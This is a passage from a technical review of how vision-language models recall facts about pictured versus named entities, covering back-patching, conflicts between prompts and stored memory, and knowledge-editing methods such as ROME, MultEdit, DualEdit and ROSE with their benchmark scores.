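The layers where inserting the stored vectors worked best also matter for the idea that images skip early recall. In Pixtral (40 layers) and Gemma (48 layers), these were middle layers, 16 to 20 and 18 to 22, well past the point where enrichment of a name begins. Only in Qwen2-VL were they early layers, and there accuracy barely changed. If the early MLP layers could supply the fact as soon as the image tokens identified the entity, the best layers should have been earlier and the gain in accuracy larger.

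When the team fed the image vectors back in up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first time in all but one combination of model and task. They attribute this to the vectors becoming less and less like those the layers processed in training.

### Why success rates differ between studies

Back-patching appears to have done much worse in the LLaVA models of *Too Late to Recall* than in the other two studies, but the three results measure different things:

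| | Biran and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | *Too Late to Recall* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two-hop questions in text | Five image tasks | Facts about pictured entities |
| Questions scored | Wrong answers where the model knew both steps | All questions | 100 that the VLM got wrong and its backbone got right |
| Choice of layers | Best pair for each question | Best setting for each model and task | One fixed block of 11 layers for each model |
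| Result | 32–66% of errors corrected | 32% of the gap closed on average, 6–13% for factual recall | 13% of errors corrected |

The freedom to choose layers explains much of the difference. Biran and colleagues picked the best pair of layers for each question, which measures what the method could achieve if we knew exactly where to patch. They say it isn't yet a practical way to run a model. *Too Late to Recall* tried the method once per question, with much wider blocks than the other image study used.

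The difference in tasks explains most of the remaining gap between the LLaVA result and the five-task average, since the figures for factual recall alone are no higher than LLaVA's. The measures aren't equivalent, because a change in accuracy also counts right answers that the patch makes wrong, while the LLaVA test included only questions the model had first answered wrong. Still, all six models that researchers have back-patched on pictured entities improved only a little.

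Both image studies patched only the image tokens. In text, Biran and colleagues also patched the last token of the prompt, which corrected more errors in the LLaMA models than patching the end of the first step (47% versus 39% for LLaMA 3 8B). Patching the last token of the prompt in a VLM might therefore recover more facts than either image study did.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful back-patch would show. Biran and colleagues take it as a sign that the model identified the intermediate entity too late for the layers that hold the second fact. Liu and colleagues argue that back-patching may instead make up for weak recall in the shallow layers by raising the probability of the entities needed for later steps. If so, a successful patch wouldn't show that the model had identified anything late.

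### The same layers but different neurons

Both comparisons included Gemma-3-12B, and their results seem to conflict. *Too Late to Recall* found that early layers at the entity's tokens matter for both pictures and names, but Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared components there.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured components at different scales. For example, if recall from a name depends on neurons 1 to 3 of a ten-neuron MLP layer and recall from a photograph depends on neurons 7 to 9, scoring whole layers would show that the same layer is important for both, while scoring individual neurons would show no overlap.

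The way each study disturbed the input adds to the difference. *Too Late to Recall* used noise, which can hide everything about a photograph, including that it shows a person. Nikankin and colleagues swapped in another photograph from the same category, so a neuron that only signals "athlete" would hardly change and would get a low score. Part of Gemma's early site for pictures may therefore be general visual processing that is the same for any athlete.

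Finding that photographs and names use the same layers is weak evidence that they trigger the same stored association. Gemma learned from images and text together, so it could have formed a separate route from pictures to the same fact, in the same layers but through different neurons.

Neurons may not be the right unit either, because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to circuits built from learned features, which are patterns of activity that researchers identify in a layer and try to interpret. They leave open whether such circuits would vary as much from one extraction to the next. For Gemma, such circuits could show whether the photograph and the name activate a common feature for Dennis Rodman even though they use different neurons.

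## Recall when the prompt contradicts the model's memory

If a prompt states that the Space Needle is in Japan and then asks for its country, a model can take "Japan" from the prompt or "United States" from its weights. Answering "United States" shows that the model recalled the fact despite the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran this test on text-only models with 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the capital. Larger models gave the stored capital more often. In Pythia-1.4b, reversing the contribution of a single attention head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88%.

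In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) applied the test to VLMs and looked at enrichment, the stage before attention extracts the answer. They asked whether a false statement has the same effect on recall when the prompt shows the entity as when it names the entity.

### False statements about known facts

The dataset has 37,970 pairs, each made up of an entity and a short passage with one false fact about it.

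| Domain | Pairs | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 2,856 | Occupation, birth year, nationality |
| Buildings | 16,230 | Country, year of completion, architect |
| Artworks | 18,884 | Artist, country where the work is now |

The passage about a building gives its architect, year and country, one of which is wrong. The false countries, architects and artists come from lists of 20, and the false years for buildings are within 20 years of the true year.

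Every prompt gives the passage, then the entity, then the question. The entity appears as either a name or a picture, and the question refers to it with a phrase such as "this person". The passage always names the entity. Because the passage comes first, the tokens of the name or picture can attend to it.

The team tested Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Ministral-3 with 8 and 14 billion. For each model, they kept only entities that the model could name from the picture and questions that it answered correctly without the false passage, both when the prompt named the entity and when it showed the picture. This left 1,088 pairs for Ministral-3-8B and 2,600 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

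The filter removes every fact that a model cannot recall from a picture, so the experiment shows how a false statement affects recall that otherwise works. The samples are also smaller than the number of pairs implies, because 476 celebrities yield 952 pairs for each type of question. Each fact seems to appear twice, probably with two different false answers.

### How often the stored answer survives

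The table gives the percentage of stored answers for four of the eight question types, first with the entity named and then with it pictured.

| Model | Occupation | Country of a building | Artist | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 → 24.6 | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 → 13.2 | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 → 77.2 | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
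| Ministral-3-14B | 59.8 → 74.5 | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 | 7.0 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 → 60.7 | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.0 → 59.9 | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 → 21.6 | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 | 2.9 → 2.9 |

Models generally kept the stored answer more often when an entity was pictured than when it was named, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was largest in Gemma-3-12B, which gave the stored country for 2.23% of named buildings and 83.04% of pictured ones. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap, and for artists the difference was reversed. The 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero in 28 of the 56 combinations of model and question type.

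Both Ministral models showed a small gap for buildings' countries because they gave the stored country for about 90% of named buildings, which left little room for an increase. The gap for birth years was small because the models nearly always followed the passage, however the prompt presented the person.

Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the gap is largest for core attributes of an entity, which the models know best. Visible clues could also contribute, because architecture can hint at a country, clothing at an occupation and style at a painter, and the filter doesn't remove questions that such clues help to answer. The gap was between −1.8 and 9.2 points for the country an artwork is in now, which a picture rarely reveals. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that VLMs often follow an image even when it contradicts common knowledge, so some "stored" answers may partly come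 from what the picture shows.

To check this, the team repeated their internal experiments separately for celebrities, buildings and artworks, and found similar trends. They consider a building's country and an artwork's artist much harder to infer from a picture than a celebrity's occupation. Buildings and artworks do avoid obvious clues such as a basketball jersey, but a model could still infer the country or artist from architectural or artistic style.

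### Switching off MLP layers at the entity

The internal experiments used the smallest model of each family and the three question types with the largest gaps: occupation, country of a building, and artist. Paraselli and colleagues measured each model's preference with a log-probability margin:

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

Here $y_p$ is the stored answer and $y_c$ is the false answer from the passage. If a model gave "United States" a probability of 0.6 and "Japan" 0.2, the margin would be log 3, or about 1.1. A negative margin means the model gives the passage's answer a higher probability than the stored one.

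They then switched off the MLP layers at the entity's tokens, five neighboring layers at a time, and moved this window through the model. For pictured entities, the margin fell substantially toward the passage's answer. The largest drop came from switching off the early layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and layers around 9 to 14 in Ministral-3-8B. The effect was much smaller for named entities. Windows of eight layers gave similar results, while smaller windows had less effect and sometimes slightly raised the margin for pictured entities in Gemma.

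Here, removing the outputs of early MLP layers at the image tokens weakened the preference for the stored answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that these layers contribute to recall. *Too Late to Recall* estimated from gradients that early layers at the image tokens matter in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

However, the experiment can't separate recalling a fact from recognizing the entity. If switching off the layers stops the model from recognizing the Space Needle, the model can still repeat the country given in the passage. To make sure that the intervention hadn't broken the model, the team checked how often it gave neither of the two answers. The rate of other answers stayed fairly low, though it rose in Ministral, where excluding them left the trend unchanged. This check doesn't rule out a recognition failure, because a model that didn't recognize the tower would probably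 still answer "Japan". Asking for the tower's name with the same layers switched off would test whether the model still recognizes it.

### Weak enrichment or suppressed enrichment

Why do the MLP layers matter so little for a named entity when the passage contradicts the stored fact? Paraselli and colleagues considered two explanations:

- Weaker enrichment: MLP layers always add less for a name than for a picture, and attention brings in the passage's answer, which outweighs the little they add.
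- Suppressed enrichment: MLP layers would add the fact about as strongly in both cases, but when the name's tokens attend to the passage, the MLP layers that follow stop adding it.

They first blocked attention from the entity's tokens to the passage, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. They left all other attention unchanged, so the question and the answer position could still draw on the passage. Then they repeated the blocking, but replaced the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens with those from the unblocked run. The model had access to the false statement in the unblocked run, so if suppression occurs, those outputs are the suppressed ones.

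The margin can rise after blocking alone under both explanations, but they predict different results for the second run. The table uses invented margins for a case where the Space Needle is named.

| Run | If attention overrides weak enrichment | If attention suppresses enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Name can't attend to the passage | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Same, with MLP outputs from the unblocked run | +0.8 | −2.5 |

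In all three models, blocking moved the margin strongly toward the stored answer for named entities, and restoring the original MLP outputs largely cancelled the shift. The passage therefore affects the name mostly through the MLP layers, as the suppression explanation predicts. For pictured entities, blocking shifted the margin only slightly, and restoring the MLP outputs changed it little further, so the passage hardly affects what the MLP layers do at the image tokens.

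Together with the ablation, this suggests that a picture can trigger enrichment at its own tokens, and that this enrichment continues even when the prompt contradicts it. Naming an entity in the text starts the same kind of enrichment, but the passage can stop it.

Because the margin combines two probabilities, it doesn't show whether the MLP layers at the name add "Japan" after attention brings it in or merely fail to add "United States". Replacing their outputs would cancel the shift in either case. Switching off these layers had little effect on the margin, which makes a strong contribution to "Japan" less likely. Reporting the two probabilities separately would resolve this.

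Paraselli and colleagues describe the attention layers as detecting a conflict, but a model may suppress its memory even when there is none. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, gave text-only models a passage that contained the correct answer. With the passage, the effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token in LLaMA-2 7B fell from 0.2 to 0.0375 on 50 prompts. The drop may be partly an artifact, because they added noise to the passage as well as the subject, so restoring the subject alone had more damage to overcome. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that in earlier work on six language models, even an unrelated passage displaced a known answer in over 60% of cases. Paraselli and colleagues could test whether suppression requires a conflict by repeating the blocking experiment with a true passage and an irrelevant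 one.

### Late identification or a poor match

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. In their account, a picture takes more layers than a name to become something the model can connect with the passage, and by then the MLP layers have already added the stored fact.

They tested this with back-patching. They ran the model without the false passage, took the image-token vectors from a layer in the second half, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the passage. The share of stored answers fell, and with vectors from late layers it came close to the share for named entities. Gemma reached that level with vectors from earlier layers than Qwen and Ministral did, and Ministral's share fell mainly with vectors from late layers. With vectors from the last layer in Qwen and Gemma, and from about layer 30 onward in Ministral, the models increasingly gave neither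 the stored answer nor the passage's answer, so the results for those layers are unreliable.

Back-patching barely improved factual recall in earlier studies, but here it favors an answer already in the prompt. Even if the early layers can't use the inserted vectors, inserting them would remove the stored fact and leave "Japan" as the obvious reply. A useful control would be to insert late vectors from a picture of a different building. If the model still answered "Japan", its answer would not depend on recognizing the Space Needle earlier.

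The timing account also has an internal tension. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, early MLP layers support the stored answer. To add a fact about the Space Needle, those layers need some representation of which building it is, so the identity can't be arriving too late for them. The researchers cite evidence of late identification from LLaVA-style models, but *Too Late to Recall* found no such delay in the Gemma and Qwen models.

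The image tokens may carry the identity early, but in a form that attention can't easily match to the name in the passage. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important neurons and heads at image tokens are largely different from those at a name. A visual representation could therefore be enough to activate the neurons that recall a fact, yet still match the words "Space Needle" poorly.

The experiment with images in the passage supports this reading. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false passage with a picture, so that it read, for example, "The person pictured is best known as a novelist." They used only celebrities and buildings, because it is hard to find several pictures of one artwork. The effects were:

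- When the question named the entity, the model gave the stored answer more often than with a written passage.
- When the question showed the same picture as the passage, it gave the stored answer less often, at a rate approaching that for a name in both places.
- When the question showed a different picture of the same entity, this reduction was weaker.

They then repeated the MLP ablation with the picture in the passage. In Gemma and Qwen, the early MLP layers supported the stored answer for named entities, the reverse of the earlier pattern. In Ministral, the early layers supported it for both named and pictured entities.

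A model can easily match two copies of one picture without knowing whom they show, but to match two different photographs of a person it must identify the person, or at least the face. The weaker effect of a different photograph therefore suggests that suppression depends on how closely the two mentions resemble each other in the early layers. In the original setup, the passage and the question use the same name, which gives named entities an advantage unrelated to how quickly the model identifies them. Replacing the name in the passage with a nickname or a description would show how much of the gap comes from this repetition.

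The layer at which information from the prompt reaches the subject can still matter, as it does in text. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave Gemma-2-9B statements such as "The capital city of Egypt was just renamed from Cairo to Beirut" among unrelated sentences. Blocking attention to the statement lowered accuracy only when they did it in about the first half of the layers. Copying the country's vectors from later layers into earlier ones raised accuracy, even when they held the copied vectors fixed to prevent extra processing. They searched for the best layers for each question, so the gains look larger than a fixed rule for choosing layers would achieve. The result supports the idea that information from a passage has to reach the subject's tokens before later tokens read from them.

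### Models and facts without the gap

Gemma-3-27B suppresses enrichment for pictured entities as well as named ones. Switching off MLP layers at the entity's tokens moved its margin much less than in Gemma-3-12B. Blocking attention to the passage raised the margin for both kinds of entity, so the passage had been suppressing the stored fact. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 72B and Ministral-3-14B still showed gaps on several question types. The study doesn't identify what in Gemma-3-27B's design or training makes the difference.

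Birth years are a different kind of exception, because switching off the MLP layers at the entity didn't move the answers toward the passage for either names or pictures. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that models may encode birth years differently or only weakly. The models already gave the passage's year almost every time, so there was little support for the stored answer to remove. The account of suppression therefore covers the facts for which the researchers found a large gap, and may not extend to every stored fact.

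### Reasoning before the answer

In *Too Late to Recall*, chain-of-thought prompting helped several models answer questions about entities shown in images. Paraselli and colleagues asked the models to name the entity, explain their reasoning in three or four sentences and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples about companies. One ended with the answer from the model's memory, and the other ended with the answer from the passage.

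| Model | Stored answers, named | Stored answers, pictured | Gap in points | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.34% | 42.64% | 27.30 | +3.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.17% | 31.12% | 15.94 | −11.27 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.50% | 33.14% | 30.63 | +0.66 |

The gap shrank only in Gemma, and mostly because the model gave more stored answers about named entities. Ministral gave about 29 points fewer stored answers in both conditions, so its gap did not change.

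If the gap arose only because the model hadn't yet named the entity in the image, writing the name should have closed it. But the image tokens remain in the prompt, and the answer position can still draw on any stored facts they contain. Reasoning would then add a second source for the answer without removing the first. The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, because it too covers only the final answers.

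### How far the preference generalizes

The gap depends on how the prompt presents the entity, and it is different from a preference for written or visual evidence. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found no fixed preference for either modality in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They kept the question in text and presented the contradicting passage either as text or as an image of the same text. On one of two datasets, nine of 13 models followed the image version more often, most of them only slightly. When a written passage and an image of another passage supported different false answers, reversing their order changed which one eight of the 13 models favored.

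*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which supplied some of the celebrity data, concluded that VLMs generally favor their memory over the prompt. Its averages include passages that call a pictured building by the wrong name, which the models often ignored. On open-ended questions where the passage stated a false fact about an entity, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage in 62% of cases and its memory in 26%. InternVL3-8B and GPT-4o mini also followed the passage more often than their memory. These passages combined an image of the entity with a false description, so the results are compatible with the finding that, for pictured entities, models are more likely to follow a false statement when the passage includes a picture.

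Rewording the question can also change the share of stored answers, by up to 95 points in the text-only tests that Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. They found that the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave the stored capital of a country about 41 points more often than the base models, so Ministral's high rates of stored answers in the VLM experiment may come largely from its language training. Paraselli and colleagues used the same basic template for names and pictures, which makes the comparison fair, but a different template could change the size of the gaps.

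The researchers acknowledge that their short, controlled prompts don't represent the variety of real use, where a user may put the picture first or mix several images with text. They also tested only open models and don't know whether the mechanism extends to much larger proprietary systems. Prompt order matters especially for their explanation. If the name "Space Needle" came before the false passage, its tokens couldn't attend to the passage, so the passage couldn't suppress enrichment at the name in the way they describe. Named entities should then behave more like pictured ones, unless the model can override the stored fact at a later position.

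## Editing facts at the layers that tracing identifies

Retraining a language model to correct one error, such as placing the Space Needle in Toronto, would be expensive. Knowledge editing instead changes a specific fact by making a small change to the trained model's weights or activations. It is also another way to study recall. If LLaVA retrieves a pictured building's city in the early MLP layers that Basu and colleagues traced, changing those layers should change its answer.

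### The MLP layer as a memory

Many editors build on Meng and colleagues' proposal that an MLP layer works as a key-value memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, write the layer's computation at one token as

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h + a)\big), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,k$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the layer, $a$ is what attention has just added, $\gamma$ is a normalization step and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The key $k$ lists how active each neuron is, and the value $m$ is what the layer adds to the token's vector. To change a fact, an editing method finds the key for the subject and alters $W_{\text{out}}$ so that this key produces a different value.

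ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, does this for text in three steps:

1. Run the model on text containing "Space Needle" and store the key $k^*$ at the last subject token, "le", in one middle layer.
2. Use gradient descent to find the value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Seattle" when the layer outputs it at that token.
3. Change the matrix $W$ (short for $W_{\text{out}}$) so that $k^*$ produces $v^*$:

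$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - W k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The factor $v^* - Wk^*$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. The rest of the expression determines which other keys the edit affects. For any key $k$, the layer's output moves by this fraction of the difference:

$$f(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

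The fraction is 1 for $k^*$ itself. Suppose, for example, that keys have two dimensions, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k^*$ is (1, 0). A token with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, and one with the key (0.1, 1) receives 10% of the change. In practice, $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of ordinary text. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions that are common in all text, so the edit depends more on what is distinctive about the subject. The change to the weight matrix is called rank-one because all its columns are multiples of a single vector.

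ROME assumes that the key identifies the subject, which is reasonable at the last token of a name. A question about "this building" in an image of the Space Needle contains no name. The key at "building" identifies the tower only if attention has already brought its identity over from the image, and no single image token represents the whole tower. An editing method for pictured entities must therefore take the key from somewhere else or change something other than the link between key and value.

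### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge an edit by three tests. Suppose the edit pairs a photograph and a question with a new answer:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the same photograph and question.
- Generality is the share for which it also gives the new answer when someone rewords the question (text generality) or replaces the photograph with an equivalent one (image generality).
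- Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the model still answers as it did before the edit. Text locality uses questions without a picture, and image locality uses questions with one.

Locality compares the edited model with the original, whether or not the original was right. An unedited model therefore scores close to 100% on both kinds of locality, and averaging all the scores favors editors that change very little. In a comparison in *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning the vision side of one model scored only 24.01% on reliability but averaged 49.78% over the five scores. Definitions of locality also vary. Li and colleagues measure how closely the model's probabilities match those from before the edit, rather than counting unchanged answers.

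The usual benchmark is MMEdit, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2023. It has 2,093 test edits for questions about photographs (E-VQA) and 1,000 for image captions (E-IC). They adapted methods for editing text-only models to VLMs and found them poorly suited. They suggested that wrong answers may come from the interaction between image and text as well as from the language model's weights. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) reports the following scores, in percent, for single edits on E-VQA to BLIP2-OPT, which compresses the image before passing it to a language model.

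| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.85 | 26.37 | 99.38 | 92.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.94 | 64.79 |
| IKE | 99.71 | 99.62 | 47.74 | 2.53 |
| SERAC | 97.60 | 97.30 | 100.0 | 3.21 |
| MEND | 95.22 | 94.17 | 99.53 | 92.35 |
| UniKE | 94.32 | 87.18 | 95.98 | 93.15 |

IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt, while SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a separate model to answer questions that seem related to them. Both nearly always gave the new answer, but they also changed about 97% of the answers to unrelated questions about pictures. MEND, a text editor that trains a separate network to turn an edit's gradient into a weight change, did well on all four measures for questions about pictures, but on captions its reliability was only 76.10% and its generality 60.30%.

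Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Fine-tuning has 100% reliability in this table, but Shi and colleagues list about 25% for two versions of it on the same model and task. This gap between implementations is larger than most of the differences between editors. Most of MMEdit's questions and captions also concern what a photograph shows, so a successful edit on them often changes recognition rather than a stored fact.

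### MultEdit

Basu and colleagues built MultEdit to use their tracing results, and they tested it on factual questions. For a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", it works as follows:

1. Run LLaVA on the photograph and question. In one of the early MLP layers, store the input to the output matrix at "building", the last token of the pointing phrase. This is the key $k$.
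2. Treat the matrix's output at that token as a free vector $z$. Adjust it by gradient descent to raise the probability of "Seattle", given the image tokens and the question. The result is $z^*$.
3. Replace the old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the one that minimizes

$$\|W k - z^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The term on the left makes the key produce the new value, and the other term keeps the weights close to the old ones. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 after trying several values. The solution needs no further training:

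$$W^* = (\lambda W_{\text{old}} + z^* k^\top)(\lambda I + k k^\top)^{-1}$$

Multiplying this out gives an equivalent form that is easier to compare with ROME:

$$W^* = W_{\text{old}} + \frac{(z^* - W_{\text{old}}k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + k^\top k}$$

MultEdit's update is therefore also rank-one. Apart from the small $\lambda$, it is ROME's update with $C$ replaced by the identity matrix. MultEdit does not account for directions that many prompts share, so in principle its edits can more easily affect answers to other questions.

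Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions from Multimodal Known that LLaVA-7B had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. They also used it to add facts about rare landmarks from Encyclopedic VQA, a benchmark of detailed knowledge questions. Editing layer 2 gave the best results among the early layers.

| | Correcting errors | Adding rare facts |
|---|---|---|
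| Probability of the right answer after the edit | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Same, with the question reworded | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

MultEdit corrected every question that LLaVA had answered wrong. Before the edits, LLaVA assigned the right answers to these questions an average probability of 0.07. MultEdit did better on every measure than fine-tuning all the layers, with or without a constraint on the weights. For rare facts, it also did less harm to answers to unrelated questions than either baseline. These results show that MultEdit is more precise than fine-tuning, but not how it ranks among editors, because the comparison doesn't include MEND, SERAC or any other editor.

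### What a successful edit shows about storage

Basu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that LLaVA stores the facts in early MLP layers. But they found that editing middle and later layers also worked, though less well. This matches *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found that in text-only models, causal tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

An edit can work at a layer where the model did not originally store the fact, partly because the editor optimizes the value it writes. Gradient descent looks for any output at "building" that leads to "Seattle", and the answer position draws most on that phrase in layers 16 and 17. A vector that the editor writes at any earlier layer can still reach the answer. Early layers may work best because the model recalls the fact there, or because an early edit leaves more layers to use the new vector.

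Another problem is that MultEdit may be linking the phrase, rather than the tower, to Seattle if the layer 2 key at "building" contains little about which building the picture shows. If the keys for photographs of the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower were so similar that the fraction $f(k)$ for the Eiffel Tower was 0.95, an edit that moved the Space Needle to Seattle would make 95% of the same change when someone asks about the Eiffel Tower.

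MultEdit's tests would probably miss this. The unrelated questions come from OK-VQA and Multimodal Movies, and most of them don't use the edited phrase. The generality test rewords the question but keeps the same picture. Some of the Encyclopedic VQA questions would make a better test, because two of the paper's examples show different houses with the same question, "In which country is this house located?" An experimenter could edit the model's answer for one house and then ask about the other. If that answer also changed, the edit would not be specific to the first house.

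### Editing the image vectors

VisEdit avoids the problem of finding a key by changing the vectors at the image tokens. In *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used two measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B to choose where to edit. They applied the logit lens to each layer's output at the last token and found that deep layers contributed more to the answer than shallow ones. They then added noise to one image token at a time and measured how much the last token's attention output changed. In the layers that contributed most, the most influential image tokens covered the objects the question mentioned.

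Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the last token gathers the meaning of the question in the shallow layers and takes information from the relevant part of the image in the deep layers. This resembles the direct route from image tokens to the answer position. They measured only the last token, so their results can't show whether earlier layers add facts at the image tokens.

VisEdit places a trainable adapter before one of the high-contribution layers. This adapter is separate from the one that connects the vision encoder to the language model. It combines the image vectors $h$ of the current input with the vectors $h_e$ from a run on the edit example, which includes the picture, the question and the new answer:

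$$\hat{h} = \text{softmax}\big(h W_1 (h_e W_2)^\top\big)\, h_e W_3$$

The three $W$ matrices are learned. Each image token takes in information from the edit example, and a further module concentrates the change on image tokens relevant to the edited question. VisEdit changes the image information that later layers receive, without changing the language model's weights or the associations stored in them. Chen and colleagues report that it did better than adapted text editors on BLIP2-OPT, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

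### Treating text and image separately

DualEdit adds a similar adapter for the text tokens. Before building it, Shi and colleagues found that text tokens received much higher attention scores than most image tokens across 1,000 samples in LLaVA-1.5. Adding noise to the text tokens and to the image tokens also affected the output differently from layer to layer. They then tested adapters on one kind of token at a time. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

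| Vectors changed | Layer | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 16 | 97.79 | 97.23 | 97.48 | 85.28 | 71.28 |
| Text tokens | 19 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.52 | 89.18 | 80.05 |
| Image tokens | 16 | 95.82 | 95.35 | 95.76 | 100.00 | 76.68 |
| Image tokens | 19 | 95.89 | 94.59 | 95.49 | 100.00 | 77.96 |

Changing text vectors gave slightly better reliability than changing image vectors. Changing image vectors gave perfect text locality, but only because a question without a picture has no image tokens to change. For the same reason, such an edit can't affect a question that names the entity instead of showing it. Reliability varied by at most 0.23 points between layers 16 and 19 for either kind of token, so the choice of layer within this range hardly mattered.

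The final version of DualEdit uses adapters to change text vectors at layer 16 and image vectors at layer 19. To protect unrelated answers, it compares the last-token vector of each new input with that of the edit example, and applies the adapters only if the two are similar enough. Shi and colleagues found that this comparison separated edited from unrelated questions much better than comparing ordinary text or image vectors. They report that DualEdit outperformed earlier VLM editors and text-model editors adapted to VLMs.

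### Adding neurons and outside examples

UniKE, from *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) by Pan, Fan and colleagues, makes two changes in the same layers. It adds neurons to the MLP layer, each with its own key and value, so that the layer's output becomes the old output plus whatever the new neurons contribute. It also shifts the output of attention toward vectors taken from a stored set of correct question-and-answer examples:

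$$h_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,h_{\text{input}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{know}}$$

Here $h_{\text{input}}$ is the usual attention output, $h_{\text{know}}$ is what attention retrieves from the most similar stored examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method combines new neurons with stored examples because the neurons tend to memorize one wording of a fact and generalize poorly, while the examples generalize well but can disturb unrelated answers. Pan and colleagues also train the system to separate what an example is about from whether its answer is true. The system uses the topic to select relevant examples and the truth signal to steer the new neurons.

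On BLIP2-OPT, UniKE had the best image locality in the table from *Beyond Binary Edits*, but MEND did better on the other three measures. On captions, UniKE generalized better than MEND (73.84% against 60.30%) but had lower text locality (76.09% against 98.18%). UniKE adds its neurons without first tracing individual facts, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stored the old answer.

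### Many edits in a row

An editor in regular use would have to make many changes to the same model. *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares editors after 1, 100 and 1,000 successive edits to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows results on VLKEB, a benchmark of knowledge questions with real-world images. All the scores except ROSE's come from the paper on LiveEdit, an earlier editor for VLMs.

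| Editor | Reliability after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits | Image locality after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.29, 75.41, 68.14 | 91.37, 82.05, 75.35 |
| MEND | 92.13, 0.56, 0.03 | 90.13, 0.07, 0.08 |
| SERAC | 89.77, 72.25, 60.93 | 14.20, 13.69, 15.04 |
| LiveEdit | 96.43, 94.56, 92.22 | 100.00, 100.00, 100.00 |
| ROSE | 100.00, 98.22, 95.24 | 98.72, 95.31, 88.39 |

MEND does well after one edit but collapses by the hundredth. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on its own editor, which uses a similar update and fell to nearly zero on most measures after ten edits. According to the paper, the network that produces the updates learns from the original model's weights, and each edit moves the model further from them.

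LiveEdit avoids this by giving each edit its own small module and choosing among the modules when a question arrives. Its memory use therefore grows with the number of edits. ROSE keeps the original MLP output matrix at one layer and edits a copy. Before each update, it removes the part of the gradient $G$ that would affect earlier edits:

$$G \leftarrow \big(G - G\,QQ^\top\big) \odot M$$

The columns of $Q$ span the inputs from earlier edits, with one summary vector for the picture and one for the question in each edit. Without the mask $M$, the update would not change the matrix's output for those inputs. $M$ allows changes only to the half of the weights that have already moved furthest from their original values. Setting the update's other entries to zero undoes some of the projection, so the update only approximately preserves the outputs for earlier inputs. Each edit can add two directions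 to $Q$, so an extremely long series would leave few directions for new edits.

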